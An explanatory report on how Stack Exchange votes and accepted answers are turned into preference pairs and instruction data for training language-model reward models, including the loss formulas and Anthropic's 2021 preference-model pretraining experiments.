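# Community votes and accepted answers as preference and instruction data for language models

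## What a vote and an accepted answer record

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer websites. The best known, Stack Overflow, is for programmers; others cover subjects such as mathematics, cooking and English usage. Anyone may post a question or an answer. Readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can accept one answer, which puts a green tick next to it. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have reused both votes and acceptances as training data. They reason that each is a human judgement about which answers are good, and that an assistant needs many such judgements to learn from.

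Stack Overflow alone holds more than 24 million questions, but programmers posted only 1,304 new ones in July 2026, down from 207,000 in March 2014, according to *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. Most of the votes that a developer can download are therefore on questions from before chatbots existed.

### Who votes, and what a vote costs

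An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. A score of 10 can come from ten upvotes, or from sixty upvotes and fifty downvotes, and most readers cannot tell which. According to an older table of user privileges on Meta Stack Exchange, the site for discussing the Stack Exchange network, established sites show the separate counts only to users with at least 1,000 reputation points.

An upvote on an answer gives its author ten reputation points, while a downvote takes two from the author and one from the voter, as Stack Overflow's *Important reputation rule changes* (2010) sets out. Users need 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote (Stack Overflow, 2025). A newcomer can reach the first threshold with one accepted answer, worth 15 points, and the second with about a dozen upvotes. People who only read the site, and never ask or answer, historically could not vote.

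In autumn 2025, Stack Overflow loosened its reputation requirement for voting by giving newer users a supply of "free votes". Its *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) explains that such requirements had once been a practical defence against spam and bad actors, but now got in the way of newcomers who might contribute. Votes in older datasets predate the change, so they come from people who had already earned points by taking part, a narrower group than the people who read the answers.

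The rules also push scores up. Users lose nothing by upvoting and need little reputation to do it, whereas downvoting an answer takes a point from the voter and requires eight times as much reputation. Poor answers therefore tend to score around zero instead of far below it, so a score of zero may mean that an answer is bad or that few people read it.

The guidance on what a vote should express is fairly loose. *Why is voting important?*, the company's help page for its workplace product, Stack Internal, recommends upvoting posts that show research effort and are useful and clear, but leaves open whom they should be useful to. Nobody checks whether the voter tried the answer or read the others. Readers may also upvote as many answers to a question as they like, so an upvote records approval of one answer by itself. Answers are compared only when somebody later sets their scores side by side.

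### What the green tick means

Only the asker can accept an answer. According to the FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, askers can accept one answer at a time, starting 15 minutes after posting the question, and can change or withdraw their choice at any time. The author of the accepted answer gets 15 points and the asker gets two. Askers can accept their own answer after 48 hours, but they earn no points for it. Most sites also pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, though Stack Overflow and some others no longer do this.

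It is less clear which answer an asker should accept. The FAQ advises accepting the one "most helpful to you, personally". Some users disagree in the comments, including one who prefers to accept the best answer to the question as asked, even when another answer met the need behind the question. A separate Meta Stack Exchange discussion, *Accepted answers*, collects official texts that contradict each other. The tick's tooltip said the asker had accepted the answer as the best, while the site's "About" page said acceptance meant only that the answer worked, not that it was the best. Some askers have presumably followed each convention, and the data don't show which one a given asker followed.

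The FAQ suggests that askers wait a day or two before accepting if no answer fully satisfies them, because a question with an accepted answer attracts less attention and a later answer sometimes shows that the accepted one wasn't the right approach. The asker can then move the tick, but only by returning to the page. A missing tick is also weak evidence against an answer, because the asker may have solved the problem and left.

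### Three things a label can mean

A developer who wants to label one of two answers to a question as better can use acceptance or score. Acceptance roughly records that an answer solved the asker's problem, and a score records readers' approval. The developer of an assistant, however, wants to know which answer is more helpful to the person asking.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) showed each person two responses to their own request and typically asked for the more helpful and honest one. Their notion of helpfulness was more specific than a voter's. By their definition, a helpful assistant attempts the task as concisely and efficiently as possible, asks for details it lacks, and steers ill-informed requests towards a better approach.

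An invented question shows how much these can differ. An accountant's Python script crashes with a text-decoding error when it opens a file exported from Excel on a Windows computer. Ten minutes later, someone posts a one-line fix that tells Python the file uses the Latin-1 encoding (an encoding is the table that matches bytes to letters). The crash goes away, the accountant accepts the fix, and over time its score reaches 31.

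The next day another user posts a long guide to text encodings. It covers why such errors happen and how to track them down in any programming language, but not which encoding this file uses. For years search engines send people with all sorts of decoding errors to the page, and the guide's score rises to 240. Three years later, a third user posts a two-sentence answer explaining that files exported this way are usually in Windows-1252, and that Latin-1 stops the crash but silently turns every euro sign into an invisible control character. That answer has a score of 6.

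The accountant accepted the two-sentence answer about euro signs because its one-line fix made the error go away. The voters, most of whom had a different file and a different error, upvoted the guide because it helped them. Both choices were reasonable. A rater asked which answer would serve the accountant best should pick the one about euro signs if they know enough to see the problem, though a hurried rater might miss it.

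Stack Overflow (2026) awards a "Populist" badge to the author of a question's top-scoring answer when it has more than double the score of an accepted answer that itself scores above 10. The author of the encoding guide would qualify. Twenty-one people earned the badge in February 2026. The company says such answers sometimes offer a different approach and sometimes replace an outdated solution. The badge covers only cases with a large score gap, so the count doesn't show how often askers and voters disagree.

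Acceptance may also be getting harder to interpret. In the same month, Stack Overflow began allowing questions that ask for opinions and experience, which may have no single right answer to accept.

### From labels to a trained model

The simpler way to use these marks is instruction tuning. A developer takes a language model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further on example requests paired with good responses. This training raises the probability that the model gives to each successive word of the response, so the model learns to imitate it. With Stack Exchange data, the request is the question and the response is an answer that the asker accepted or the voters liked. The developer doesn't use the answers ranked below it. Askell and colleagues point out that a developer must choose between imitating only the very best examples, which leaves fewer to train on, and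 imitating many more, which means copying their lower quality.

The other way is to keep the weaker answers and train the model on how they differ from the better ones. This uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same question, with one labelled better. People can supply these labels more easily than they can write model answers, because they are often better at choosing between two responses than at writing one (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025).

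Developers use the pairs to train a preference model, which many papers call a reward model. This is usually a language model modified to read a question and an answer and return a single number instead of predicting the next word. Papers often call that number a score too, but this report calls it a rating to distinguish it from the votes.

The ratings have to be tied to the labels somehow, and the usual tie is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for turning two ratings into a probability. As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives it, in slightly different notation:

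P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the preference model's ratings of answers A and B. If r_A is 1.2 and r_B is 0.2, the difference is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is 0.73, so the model in effect gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred.

The Bradley–Terry loss penalises bad predictions during training. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the label favours. If the label favours A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If it favours B, to which the model gave a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Two equal ratings give a loss of 0.69 whichever answer the label favours. Askell and colleagues write the loss as log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)), which is equivalent.

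After each batch of pairs, training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, which raises the favoured answer's rating relative to the other's. The size of this push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome opposite to the label. In the example, that probability is 0.27 if the label agrees with the model and 0.73 if it doesn't. Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore move the ratings most, which helps when they are right but hinders training when they are accidents of voting.

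The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. This suits vote data quite well, because a popular question lifts the scores of all its answers, and a comparison within one question removes some of that effect. It also means the loss never directly compares answers to different questions.

A preference model learns the odds that the label will fall on A, whatever the label means. Suppose that among many pairs like this one the label favours A 73 per cent of the time. The average loss is then lowest when the ratings differ by about 1.0, which is the logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27. If the labels come from raters who chose the more helpful answer, those are odds about helpfulness as the raters saw it, but if they come from votes, they are odds about which answer has the higher score. A preference model that rated the encoding guide far above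 the two sentences about euro signs would have a very low loss on that pair, even though the accountant had been badly served.

Preference models are mostly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow users' questions, normally by instruction tuning. Second, the developer collects human preferences and trains a preference model on them. Third, the language model writes answers, the preference model rates them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make highly rated answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Errors in the preference model therefore spread to the language model, because it is trained to produce whatever gets a high rating.

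Instruction tuning and RLHF are both still used, but they are no longer the only stages of an assistant's training. Lambert describes a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. He says preference training now mostly shapes style and the subtler qualities people like in an answer, which are hard to write down as a rule.

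### Why developers turned to votes

RLHF needs a lot of human judgement. People could in principle rate the language model's answers directly during the last step, without a preference model, but Hugging Face's tutorial *Using LLaMA models with TRL* calls this "expensive and slow" because training needs many samples and people take time to read. A preference model avoids the delay, but someone still has to supply the pairs of answers used to train it.

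Purpose-made pairs are also costly and slow to produce. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of preference models, reports that each annotation took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week over about nine months. At that pace, a million pairs would take about six to ten years.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher estimate of $1.30 to $1.55 a sample. The paper divides the crowdworker bill of an earlier project, at least $60,000, by the number of samples the project produced, so the estimate is rough and covers only labour. At that rate, a million samples would cost well over a million dollars.

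Stack Exchange users had already judged answers without pay. The Hugging Face tutorial describes a Stack Exchange dataset of over 10 million instructions and uses the scores of two answers to infer which one users preferred. Askell and colleagues drew on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and typically had millions of public pairs, compared with thousands or tens of thousands in a purpose-made dataset. They planned to train a preference model on the public data first and then on the scarcer, more specific comparisons, hoping it would need fewer of them.

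The company behind Stack Overflow now presents the reuse of the site's content for AI as part of its business. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which the company's head of community describes the site's "human-validated content" as material for training and improving AI models.

The argument from cost has weakened since 2021, however, because language models can now do the labelling. Banerjee and colleagues had one model write the conversations and candidate responses and another choose between the responses. This cost about one cent per pair for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries, so a million pairs would cost $10,000 to $20,000. Votes are still cheaper, since a developer pays only to download and clean them, but the saving is small compared with the other costs of training a large model.

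## How scores are turned into preference pairs

A question page shows a score for each answer and marks at most one as accepted. To turn this information into preference pairs, a developer needs a rule for deciding which of two answers counts as better. Published rules differ in how they treat acceptance, ties and the time of posting, so the same page can yield six pairs under one rule and none under another.

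An invented question with four answers illustrates the differences. Answer A has a score of 40, B has 12, C has 9, and D has −2. The asker accepted B.

### Votes and the green tick

Askell and colleagues converted each Stack Exchange score to a whole-number value:

value = log2(1 + score), rounded to the nearest integer, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative score gets a value of −1 instead. (The paper has "upvotes" where this formula has the score, but only a net total can be negative.)

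For A, log2(41) is 5.36, which rounds to 5. For B, log2(13) is 3.70, which rounds to 4, and the tick raises it to 5. C gets 3 and D gets −1. The recipe takes two answers with different values from each question and skips the question if all its answers have the same value. A and B tie, so they can't form a pair, and the recipe takes one of the other five possible pairs.

The logarithm sorts scores into bands that widen as scores rise. Scores from 11 to 21 have a value of 4, and scores from 22 to 44 have a value of 5. The rule therefore removes the difference between 25 and 40 votes, which may be due to chance differences in traffic. But the bands are very narrow at the bottom of the scale. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 have values of 0, 1 and 2, so a single vote can still determine which answer is labelled as preferred.

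Acceptance is also equivalent to more votes when an answer is already popular. Adding 1 to a base-2 logarithm has the same effect as doubling the number inside it, so before rounding, acceptance is equivalent to 13 extra votes for B but only one for an answer with a score of zero.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, used a simpler rule. It counted acceptance as one more upvote, then picked two answers with different totals at random and preferred the one with the higher total. B's total becomes 13, so the order is A, B, C, D, and all six pairs are valid. If A and B were picked, the label would favour A, although the asker chose B. Under this rule, acceptance can only break a tie between two scores or create one.

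The two rules thus give the asker's judgement different weight relative to the crowd's. Askell and colleagues' rule counts the asker as a dozen or so voters in B's case, while Wang and colleagues' rule counts the asker as one. An asker has usually tried the answer on the actual problem, which is a reason to give the tick extra weight, but it is hard to see why that weight should grow with the answer's popularity.

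Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, took up to ten pairs from each question for its public dataset *StackExchange Paired*. Each pair has a higher-rated and a lower-rated answer. The worked question has four answers, which make at most six pairs, so the limit doesn't affect it. A question with 20 answers could make 190 pairs, and without a limit a few questions with many answers would supply much of the data.

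Askell and colleagues added one more step, called binarisation. Suppose the recipe has picked answers A and C, with A better. Binarisation replaces this pair with two new ones, in which each answer has a label placed in front of its text. In the first pair, A labelled "GOOD" is preferred to A labelled "BAD". In the second, C labelled "BAD" is preferred to C labelled "GOOD". This doubles the number of pairs, and the model learns to recognise which label suits each answer instead of comparing A with C.

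### Adding the time of posting

A score also depends on how long readers have been able to see an answer, and none of the rules above corrects for that. Stanford researchers tried to correct for it in Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums. They kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. They reasoned that readers probably do prefer a comment that scores higher despite having had less time to collect votes, whereas an earlier comment may be ahead only because it was more visible.

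One line in the dataset's documentation reverses the order, requiring the preferred comment to be "no later than" the other. This looks like a mistake, because the documentation's introduction and its definition of the field that records the time between the two comments both describe the preferred comment as the later one. So does *Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023).

A successor, SHP-2, extends the method to Stack Exchange. Its documentation repeats the slip, but its sample data follow the later-comment rule. In one pair from the site for academics, the preferred answer has a score of 5 and was posted about six hours after the other, which has a score of 2. SHP-2 ignores whether an answer was accepted and leaves out Stack Exchange answers with a score of zero. It keeps those with negative scores, on the grounds that voters on these sites usually downvote an answer for being wrong,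 which is useful information.

Under this rule, the pairs from the worked question depend on the order in which its answers were posted. If the order was A, B, C, D, no later answer outscores an earlier one, so the question supplies no pairs. If the order was reversed, it supplies all six. If the order was B, C, A, D, it supplies two, A over B and A over C.

The time rule removes one bias but may add another. In every pair it keeps, the preferred answer is the later one. Later answers may differ from early ones in ways that have little to do with quality, such as mentioning what other people have already suggested, and a preference model could learn to reward those differences. The rule also discards every case in which the first answer was the best.

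The Stanford researchers also required a score of at least 2 for each Reddit comment, where scores start at 1, and at least 10 for the post. They excluded edited posts, and comments by moderators or by the person who wrote the post. They collected at most 50 comments from each post, which can still make up to 1,225 pairs. They warn that a model can easily overfit, learning the particular comments instead of what makes a comment good, because the same comment appears in many pairs. They suggest capping the number of pairs from each post.

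### What the rules throw away

Each of these rules needs two answers to the same question with different totals, and most questions don't have them. In the Stack Exchange data that Wang and colleagues collected, most questions had only one answer, most answers had fewer than ten upvotes, and many answers had no votes. Askell and colleagues got 5.8 million training pairs, one per question, from a network whose largest site alone now has more than 24 million questions.

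Some developers discard more. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), a Microsoft Research study that combined votes with other sources of pairs, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues kept a Stack Exchange question only if it had at least two answers, one of them had a positive score, and one answer had 30 per cent more votes than another. They kept 905,000 questions, with about 3.4 answers each. They sampled by question and used all of a question's pairs together, so that questions with many answers didn't dominate.

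A good answer can't enter a pair if it is the only answer to its question, even if the asker accepted it. It can still serve as an example for instruction tuning. The questions that remain attracted several people to answer and at least a few to vote, so they probably lean towards common problems and matters of opinion, and away from obscure faults that only one person knew how to fix. A preference model trained on the pairs has little direct evidence about those faults.

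### Using the size of the gap

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only which answer won, so it treats A's 40-to-9 win over C the same way as B's 12-to-9 win over C. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives a real example from SHP. Someone asked a baking forum whether other people also cut the sugar in recipes. A comment explaining how sugar balances rich ingredients scored 101, and three others, mostly from people who like less sugar, scored 15, 14 and 9. Under ordinary labels, 15 over 14 counts as just as firm a preference as 101 over 9.

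The crudest remedy is to drop pairs with close scores. The Stanford researchers suggest using only pairs in which one comment has, for example, at least twice the score of the other. In the worked question, that would keep A over B and A over C but drop B over C. On their cooking data, a model trained with this filter and at most five pairs per post predicted held-out votes more accurately wherever the ratio between the two scores was below 3.5, and did no worse elsewhere. They changed the filter and the cap together, so both may have contributed to the gain.

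Rosset and colleagues kept the narrow wins but asked less of them. They replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin loss:

loss = max(0, m − (r_better − r_worse)), where m = log10(votes of better / votes of worse)

Here r is the preference model's rating of an answer, and m, the margin, is how far the better answer's rating should exceed the other's. For A over B, m is log10(40/12), or 0.52. If the model rates A only 0.30 above B, the loss is 0.22, and training pushes the ratings apart. The loss is zero once the lead reaches 0.52. The margin is 1 when the better answer's score is ten times the other's, and 2 when it is a hundred times. Rosset and colleagues report that this margin worked best. The formula doesn't work for D, because a negative ratio has no real logarithm, so a developer has to drop such answers or adjust their scores first.

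Cho and colleagues, at Korea University, turned the two scores into a probability and trained the model to match it. Their derivation starts from an unknown number θ, the probability that a reader would prefer the first answer to the second. Before seeing any votes, they assume that θ follows a Beta(c, c) distribution, a bell-like curve centred on one half when c is above 1, and completely flat when c equals 1. Its height at θ is proportional to

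θ^(c−1) × (1 − θ)^(c−1)

They then treat each vote as one reader's choice between the two answers. If v1 votes went to the first answer and v2 to the second, the probability of that outcome is proportional to

θ^v1 × (1 − θ)^v2

Bayes' rule says to multiply the two expressions. The exponents add up, and the result is another Beta distribution, Beta(v1 + c, v2 + c). Cho and colleagues take its mean as the target, because the mean is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error:

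p = (v1 + c) / (v1 + v2 + 2c)

The constant c works like c imaginary votes for each side. The larger it is, the more real votes it takes to move the target away from one half. Cho and colleagues found that c = 1 worked best. With that setting, the cheesecake comment with 101 votes gets a target of 0.91 against the one with 9, while 15 against 14 gets 0.52. For the worked question, the two methods give these figures:

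| Pair | Scores | Margin, Rosset and colleagues | Target probability, Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 40 and 9 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| A over B | 40 and 12 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| B over C | 12 and 9 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

The target p replaces the certainty in the usual loss. If d is the difference between the two ratings, the loss becomes

loss = −p × ln(sigmoid(d)) − (1 − p) × ln(sigmoid(−d))

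The loss is lowest when sigmoid(d) equals p, or d = ln((v1 + c) / (v2 + c)). For A over B, d is ln(41/13), or about 1.15. An ordinary label is equivalent to setting p to 1, so training can always lower the loss a little more by pulling the ratings further apart.

With c = 1, this ideal difference equals the gap between the two answers' values under Askell and colleagues' formula, ignoring the base of the logarithm, the rounding and the bonus for acceptance. Rosset and colleagues' margin is nearly the same quantity. All three methods measure how far one answer beat the other by the logarithm of a ratio of votes. Askell and colleagues used it only to decide which answer won, Rosset and colleagues used it as a minimum lead, and Cho and colleagues pulled the difference between the ratings towards it, whether that difference was too large or too small.

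### Did the vote-based target help?

Cho and colleagues tested their target with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate preference model. DPO in effect rates an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began. They trained two models on SHP, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B, both small and old by current standards. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each model's answers from before and after preference training. A win rate above 50 per cent for the later answers means the training helped.

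On 805 general prompts, ordinary DPO made LLaMA much worse, with a win rate of 32.7 per cent, while DPO with the vote-based target reached 55.4 per cent. Most of that improvement doesn't depend on the votes, since DPO with a constant target of 0.7 for every pair reached 52.1 per cent. The votes therefore account for about three points, and each figure has a reported standard deviation of about 1.5 points. For Pythia, the vote-based target raised the win rate from 55.9 to 57.1 per cent, a difference within the noise, while the constant target lowered it to 49.6 per cent.

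They also adapted identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed difference between the two ratings. Their version multiplies that difference by 2p − 1, which reduces it to 82 per cent of its original size for a pair with scores of 101 and 9, and to 3 per cent for a pair with 15 and 14. This made almost no difference to either model on the general prompts. On prompts from SHP's forums, Pythia's win rate rose from 50.9 to 54.8 per cent, and LLaMA's rose by less than one percentage point. The safest conclusion is that softening the labels can prevent serious damage, and basing it on votes adds a small benefit in some settings.

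Weighting pairs by the score gap also reinforces any other traits shared by comments that won by a wide gap. In SHP, these comments were about 15 per cent longer on average than those that won by a narrow gap, and the models trained with vote-based targets wrote longer answers than those trained without them.

The derivation also wrongly treats the scores of A and B as the result of a poll in which 52 people compared the two answers and 40 chose A. Readers can upvote both answers, many will have seen only one, and a net score isn't a count of people. The formula also reacts strongly to tiny samples. With c = 1, one vote against none gives a target of 0.67, higher than the 0.57 for 12 against 9.

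More votes can also push the target further towards the less useful answer. In the earlier example of the accountant's script, the general guide had 240 votes and the more useful answer about euro signs had 6, so the target is 0.97 in favour of the guide.

### Do wider gaps make better pairs?

Wang and colleagues tested whether pairs with a small difference in votes are worth training on. They sorted their Stack Exchange pairs into four groups by the difference between the two answers' vote totals and compared preference models trained on each group. Their five benchmarks measure how often a model rates the better of two responses higher. PPE-Human uses choices by real chatbot users, and PPE-Objective uses questions with checkable answers. RMB relies mainly on GPT-4's judgements, with human checks. RewardBench and RM-Bench each cover chat, safety and reasoning or coding tasks, and include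 responses with deliberate flaws.

| Benchmark | 1–2 votes apart | 3–5 votes apart | 6–10 votes apart | 11 or more votes apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 63.1 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| PPE-Objective | 59.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| RMB | 73.8 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 79.9 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| RM-Bench | 75.2 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 71.1 |

They concluded that the size of the difference doesn't affect performance. That is fair for the average of the five benchmarks, which stays between 70.3 and 71.3 per cent, but too strong for RewardBench, where the group with the narrowest differences trails the others by 4.3 to 5.6 points. When Wang and colleagues trained on different mixtures of Stack Exchange topics, RewardBench results ranged only from 83.3 to 85.7, so the narrowest group's 79.9 is probably more than noise. RM-Bench scores move in the opposite direction, falling from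 75.2 to 71.1 as the difference grows. Training on pairs with larger differences seems to help with some kinds of comparison and hurt with others, and the two effects roughly cancel out in the average.

Pairs decided by one or two votes do surprisingly well, even though some rest on the asker's tick alone, since acceptance counts as a vote. This may be partly because these benchmarks check only which response gets the higher rating, not by how much. Suppose that the answer with more votes is better in only 60 per cent of these pairs. A model trained on enough of them would learn to rate the two answers only slightly apart, but it would still usually rate the better one higher, and the benchmark would count that as correct. The size of the difference matters more in RLHF, where a larger one can lead to a larger update to the language model.

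The groups differ in the popularity of their questions as well as the reliability of their labels. Only a fairly popular question can produce a difference of 11 votes, so the widest group leaves out quiet pages. And a difference of two votes could mean 2 against 0 or 102 against 100, which ratio-based methods would treat very differently. This may be why the result seems to conflict with Stanford's finding that filtering helps. The Stanford researchers filtered by ratio and tested how well a model predicted votes on the same cooking forum, whereas Wang and colleagues sorted by difference and tested on other kinds of data. To separate the effect of the gap from that of popularity, a developer would have to compare narrow and wide wins from questions with similar numbers of votes.

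## The 2021 experiments in pretraining preference models on votes

Askell and colleagues first trained their preference models on public pairs so that they would need fewer purpose-made comparisons. They called this step preference-model pretraining (PMP).

Askell and colleagues had reason to expect good comparisons to stay scarce. When they asked crowdworkers to compare assistants of different sizes, ratings rose steadily as the models grew from about 200 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. They suspected that the two largest models did differ in ability, but that the workers, who had only brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, couldn't see the difference. If so, comparing better models would require better-trained people, and each comparison would cost more.

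### Three stages of training

The first stage was ordinary language-model training on 400 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), mostly from web pages and books. In the second stage, PMP, the researchers gave each model an extra output for its rating and trained it on the public pairs for one pass. In the third, they tuned the model on comparisons for a particular task. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, was a tenth of its original value during PMP and a hundredth during tuning.

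They did this with seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and also tuned each model without PMP. They measured the benefit of PMP as the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Accuracy here is usually the share of unseen pairs in which the model rates the better text higher.

The public pairs came from three sources:

| Source | Training pairs | Which text counted as better |
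|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | The answer with the higher value, based on its score and acceptance |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The version that an editor restored after suspected vandalism |

Of the three data sources, only Stack Exchange and Reddit supplied votes. Each Reddit pair consisted of two comment threads that were identical except for the last comment. The researchers took these pairs from about 50 forums that they thought had the best data. They left out a popular forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, because it overlapped with one of their tuning sets. They also combined the three sources into a "Mix" that was about 70 per cent Stack Exchange.

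The experiments used seven tuning sets. One had 64,000 training pairs of summaries that paid workers had compared. Another, HellaSwag, involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a described event. The other five test moral judgement. Four require a verdict, such as whether an action is acceptable, and the fifth requires judging which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it.

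### Why the labels GOOD and BAD worked better than a ranking

Before PMP, the researchers binarised the pairs from all three sources, so a pair in which answer A beat answer B became two pairs with labels in front of the text:

GOOD:A beats BAD:A

BAD:B beats GOOD:B

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two ratings, so anything the model adds to A's rating under both labels cancels out. These pairs don't directly train the model to rate A above B.

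The label still depends on the other answer in the pair. An answer with a score of 40 is labeled BAD if the other scored 90, and an answer with a score of 2 is labeled GOOD if the other scored 0.

After tuning on 500 pairs, models pretrained on binarised data were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than those pretrained on the original ranked pairs. At 5,000 tuning pairs, the advantage was about 2 points. The results varied a lot between tuning sets.

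This surprised some of the researchers. In the same paper, preference modelling did much better than imitating good examples on tasks with degrees of quality, such as summarising, but hardly any better on tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as writing code that passes tests. The researchers might therefore have expected ranked data to be more useful for PMP too.

Askell and colleagues suggested afterwards that a learned ranking hinders a model when the next task needs a different one. For example, Stack Exchange voters might reward a long, thorough answer, whereas people judging summaries might prefer a short one. A model that has learned the voters' ranking must first unlearn it, while a model trained on binarised pairs has learned which features matter but has less of a fixed order to unlearn.

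The researchers tested this idea on an artificial task, where they could control how much two rankings disagreed. They put all 676 two-letter combinations, from AA to ZZ, in a random order. Each pair had two texts, each repeating a different combination, and the model was meant to prefer the text whose combination came earlier in the order.

They then made four scrambled versions of the order by making 10, 40, 160 or 640 swaps between randomly chosen combinations. Ten swaps leave about 97 per cent of the combinations untouched, while 640 leave about 15 per cent. A binarised dataset used the original order but recorded only whether each combination was in the top half (GOOD) or the bottom half (BAD).

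They pretrained a model on each dataset and tuned all five on the original order. The more scrambled the pretraining order, the more tuning pairs a model needed. Beyond a certain point, the model did worse than one with no PMP. The binarised data worked about as well as the order with 40 swaps.

The experiment is good evidence that a wrong ranking takes effort to unlearn. It is weaker evidence for binarisation, because the GOOD and BAD labels came from the original order, which the models were about to learn. Votes are more like one of the scrambled orders, and the researchers didn't binarise any of those. Doing so would have mislabelled any combination that scrambling had moved from the top half to the bottom.

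The format of the tuning data may also explain part of the 5-point advantage. For the four moral-judgement sets that require a verdict, the researchers turned each item into a pair with the same text twice, once with the right label and once with the wrong one. Binarised PMP had already trained its models on pairs of almost the same form.

### Adding a language-modelling loss

PMP worked well only when the researchers combined two kinds of training:

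total loss = λ × preference loss + μ × language-modelling loss on the better text

The preference loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. The language-modelling loss is the same as in the first stage, and penalises the model for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The constants λ and μ weight the two losses, and the researchers set both to 1.

The researchers compared this combination with each loss alone and with no PMP. The preference loss alone helped when there were very few tuning pairs, but as the number grew, the model fell behind one that had skipped PMP. The language-modelling loss alone made little difference, which isn't surprising, since it only continues the first stage. The combination consistently did better than no PMP, and better than either loss alone. The published example uses Reddit for PMP and then tunes on summaries and HellaSwag, but they saw the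 same pattern with their other data.

They hypothesise that the preference loss alone lets a model rely on trivial clues, such as the length of a text or how often certain words occur. If longer answers usually win, a model can predict many of the labels without learning much about what makes an answer good. Binarisation doesn't prevent this, because even though the two texts in a pair are equally long, their length can still indicate whether GOOD or BAD is the right label. A model that also has to predict the text must keep track of its content.

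With binarised pairs, the favoured text in the second pair is the worse answer with BAD in front of it. The extra loss therefore also trains the model to write bad answers, though only after that label.

Later work partly supports the extra loss. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, added a similar loss to the ordinary training of a preference model, with no PMP stage. On comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that differed from the training data, accuracy rose from 70.3 to 78.7 per cent with 40,000 training pairs and from 73.4 to 79.8 per cent with 400,000. It rose by only one to three points on data similar to the training data.

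Yang and colleagues explain the benefit differently. The part of the model that produces the rating starts with random values, and training the rest of the model to work with it can distort what the model learned from predicting text. Both explanations could be true, and both fit the larger gains on unfamiliar data.

In *Everyone Deserves A Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave the language-modelling loss more weight in a stage resembling PMP. This made the preference model less accurate on all their general tests, but it lost less of that general ability when they later tuned it for a specialised domain.

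### How much PMP helped, and where

With 500 tuning pairs, PMP on the Mix clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the larger models, but less. On most tasks, the benefit for the 52-billion-parameter model was clearest below about 10,000 pairs. Askell and colleagues show these gains only in charts, without giving the numbers.

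Ten thousand pairs would cost between $1,000 and $7,000 at the 10 to 70 cents per annotation that the Skywork team later estimated. A developer who can buy ordinary comparisons at that price may not save much through PMP. PMP is more valuable when each comparison needs a doctor or a specialist programmer, or when the developer needs comparisons for many separate tasks.

How well a model predicted the public labels didn't reliably indicate how much it would gain from pretraining on them. The largest model did worse on unseen PMP pairs than the trend among the smaller ones suggested, possibly because it had too little data or because the labels were too noisy to predict any better. Yet pretraining still helped it much more than the smaller models when the researchers fine-tuned it on other tasks.

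All three sources helped, even when the tuning task was very different from the PMP data, such as tuning on summaries after pretraining on Stack Exchange answers. The charts show separate results for each source, but the researchers don't say which was best. A ranking would be hard to interpret because Stack Exchange supplied four to five times as many pairs as either of the others. To measure the effect of quantity, a developer has to vary the number of vote pairs directly, as Wang and colleagues later did on a larger scale.

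Pretraining on the Wikipedia pairs also helped, though they contain no votes, only passages before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism. Some of the benefit of PMP therefore probably comes from general practice at telling better text from worse, rather than from votes. The researchers also combined two summary-rating models, one pretrained on Reddit and the other on Stack Exchange, and gained only about half a percentage point in accuracy. Despite their different pretraining data, the two models were probably making mostly the same mistakes by then.

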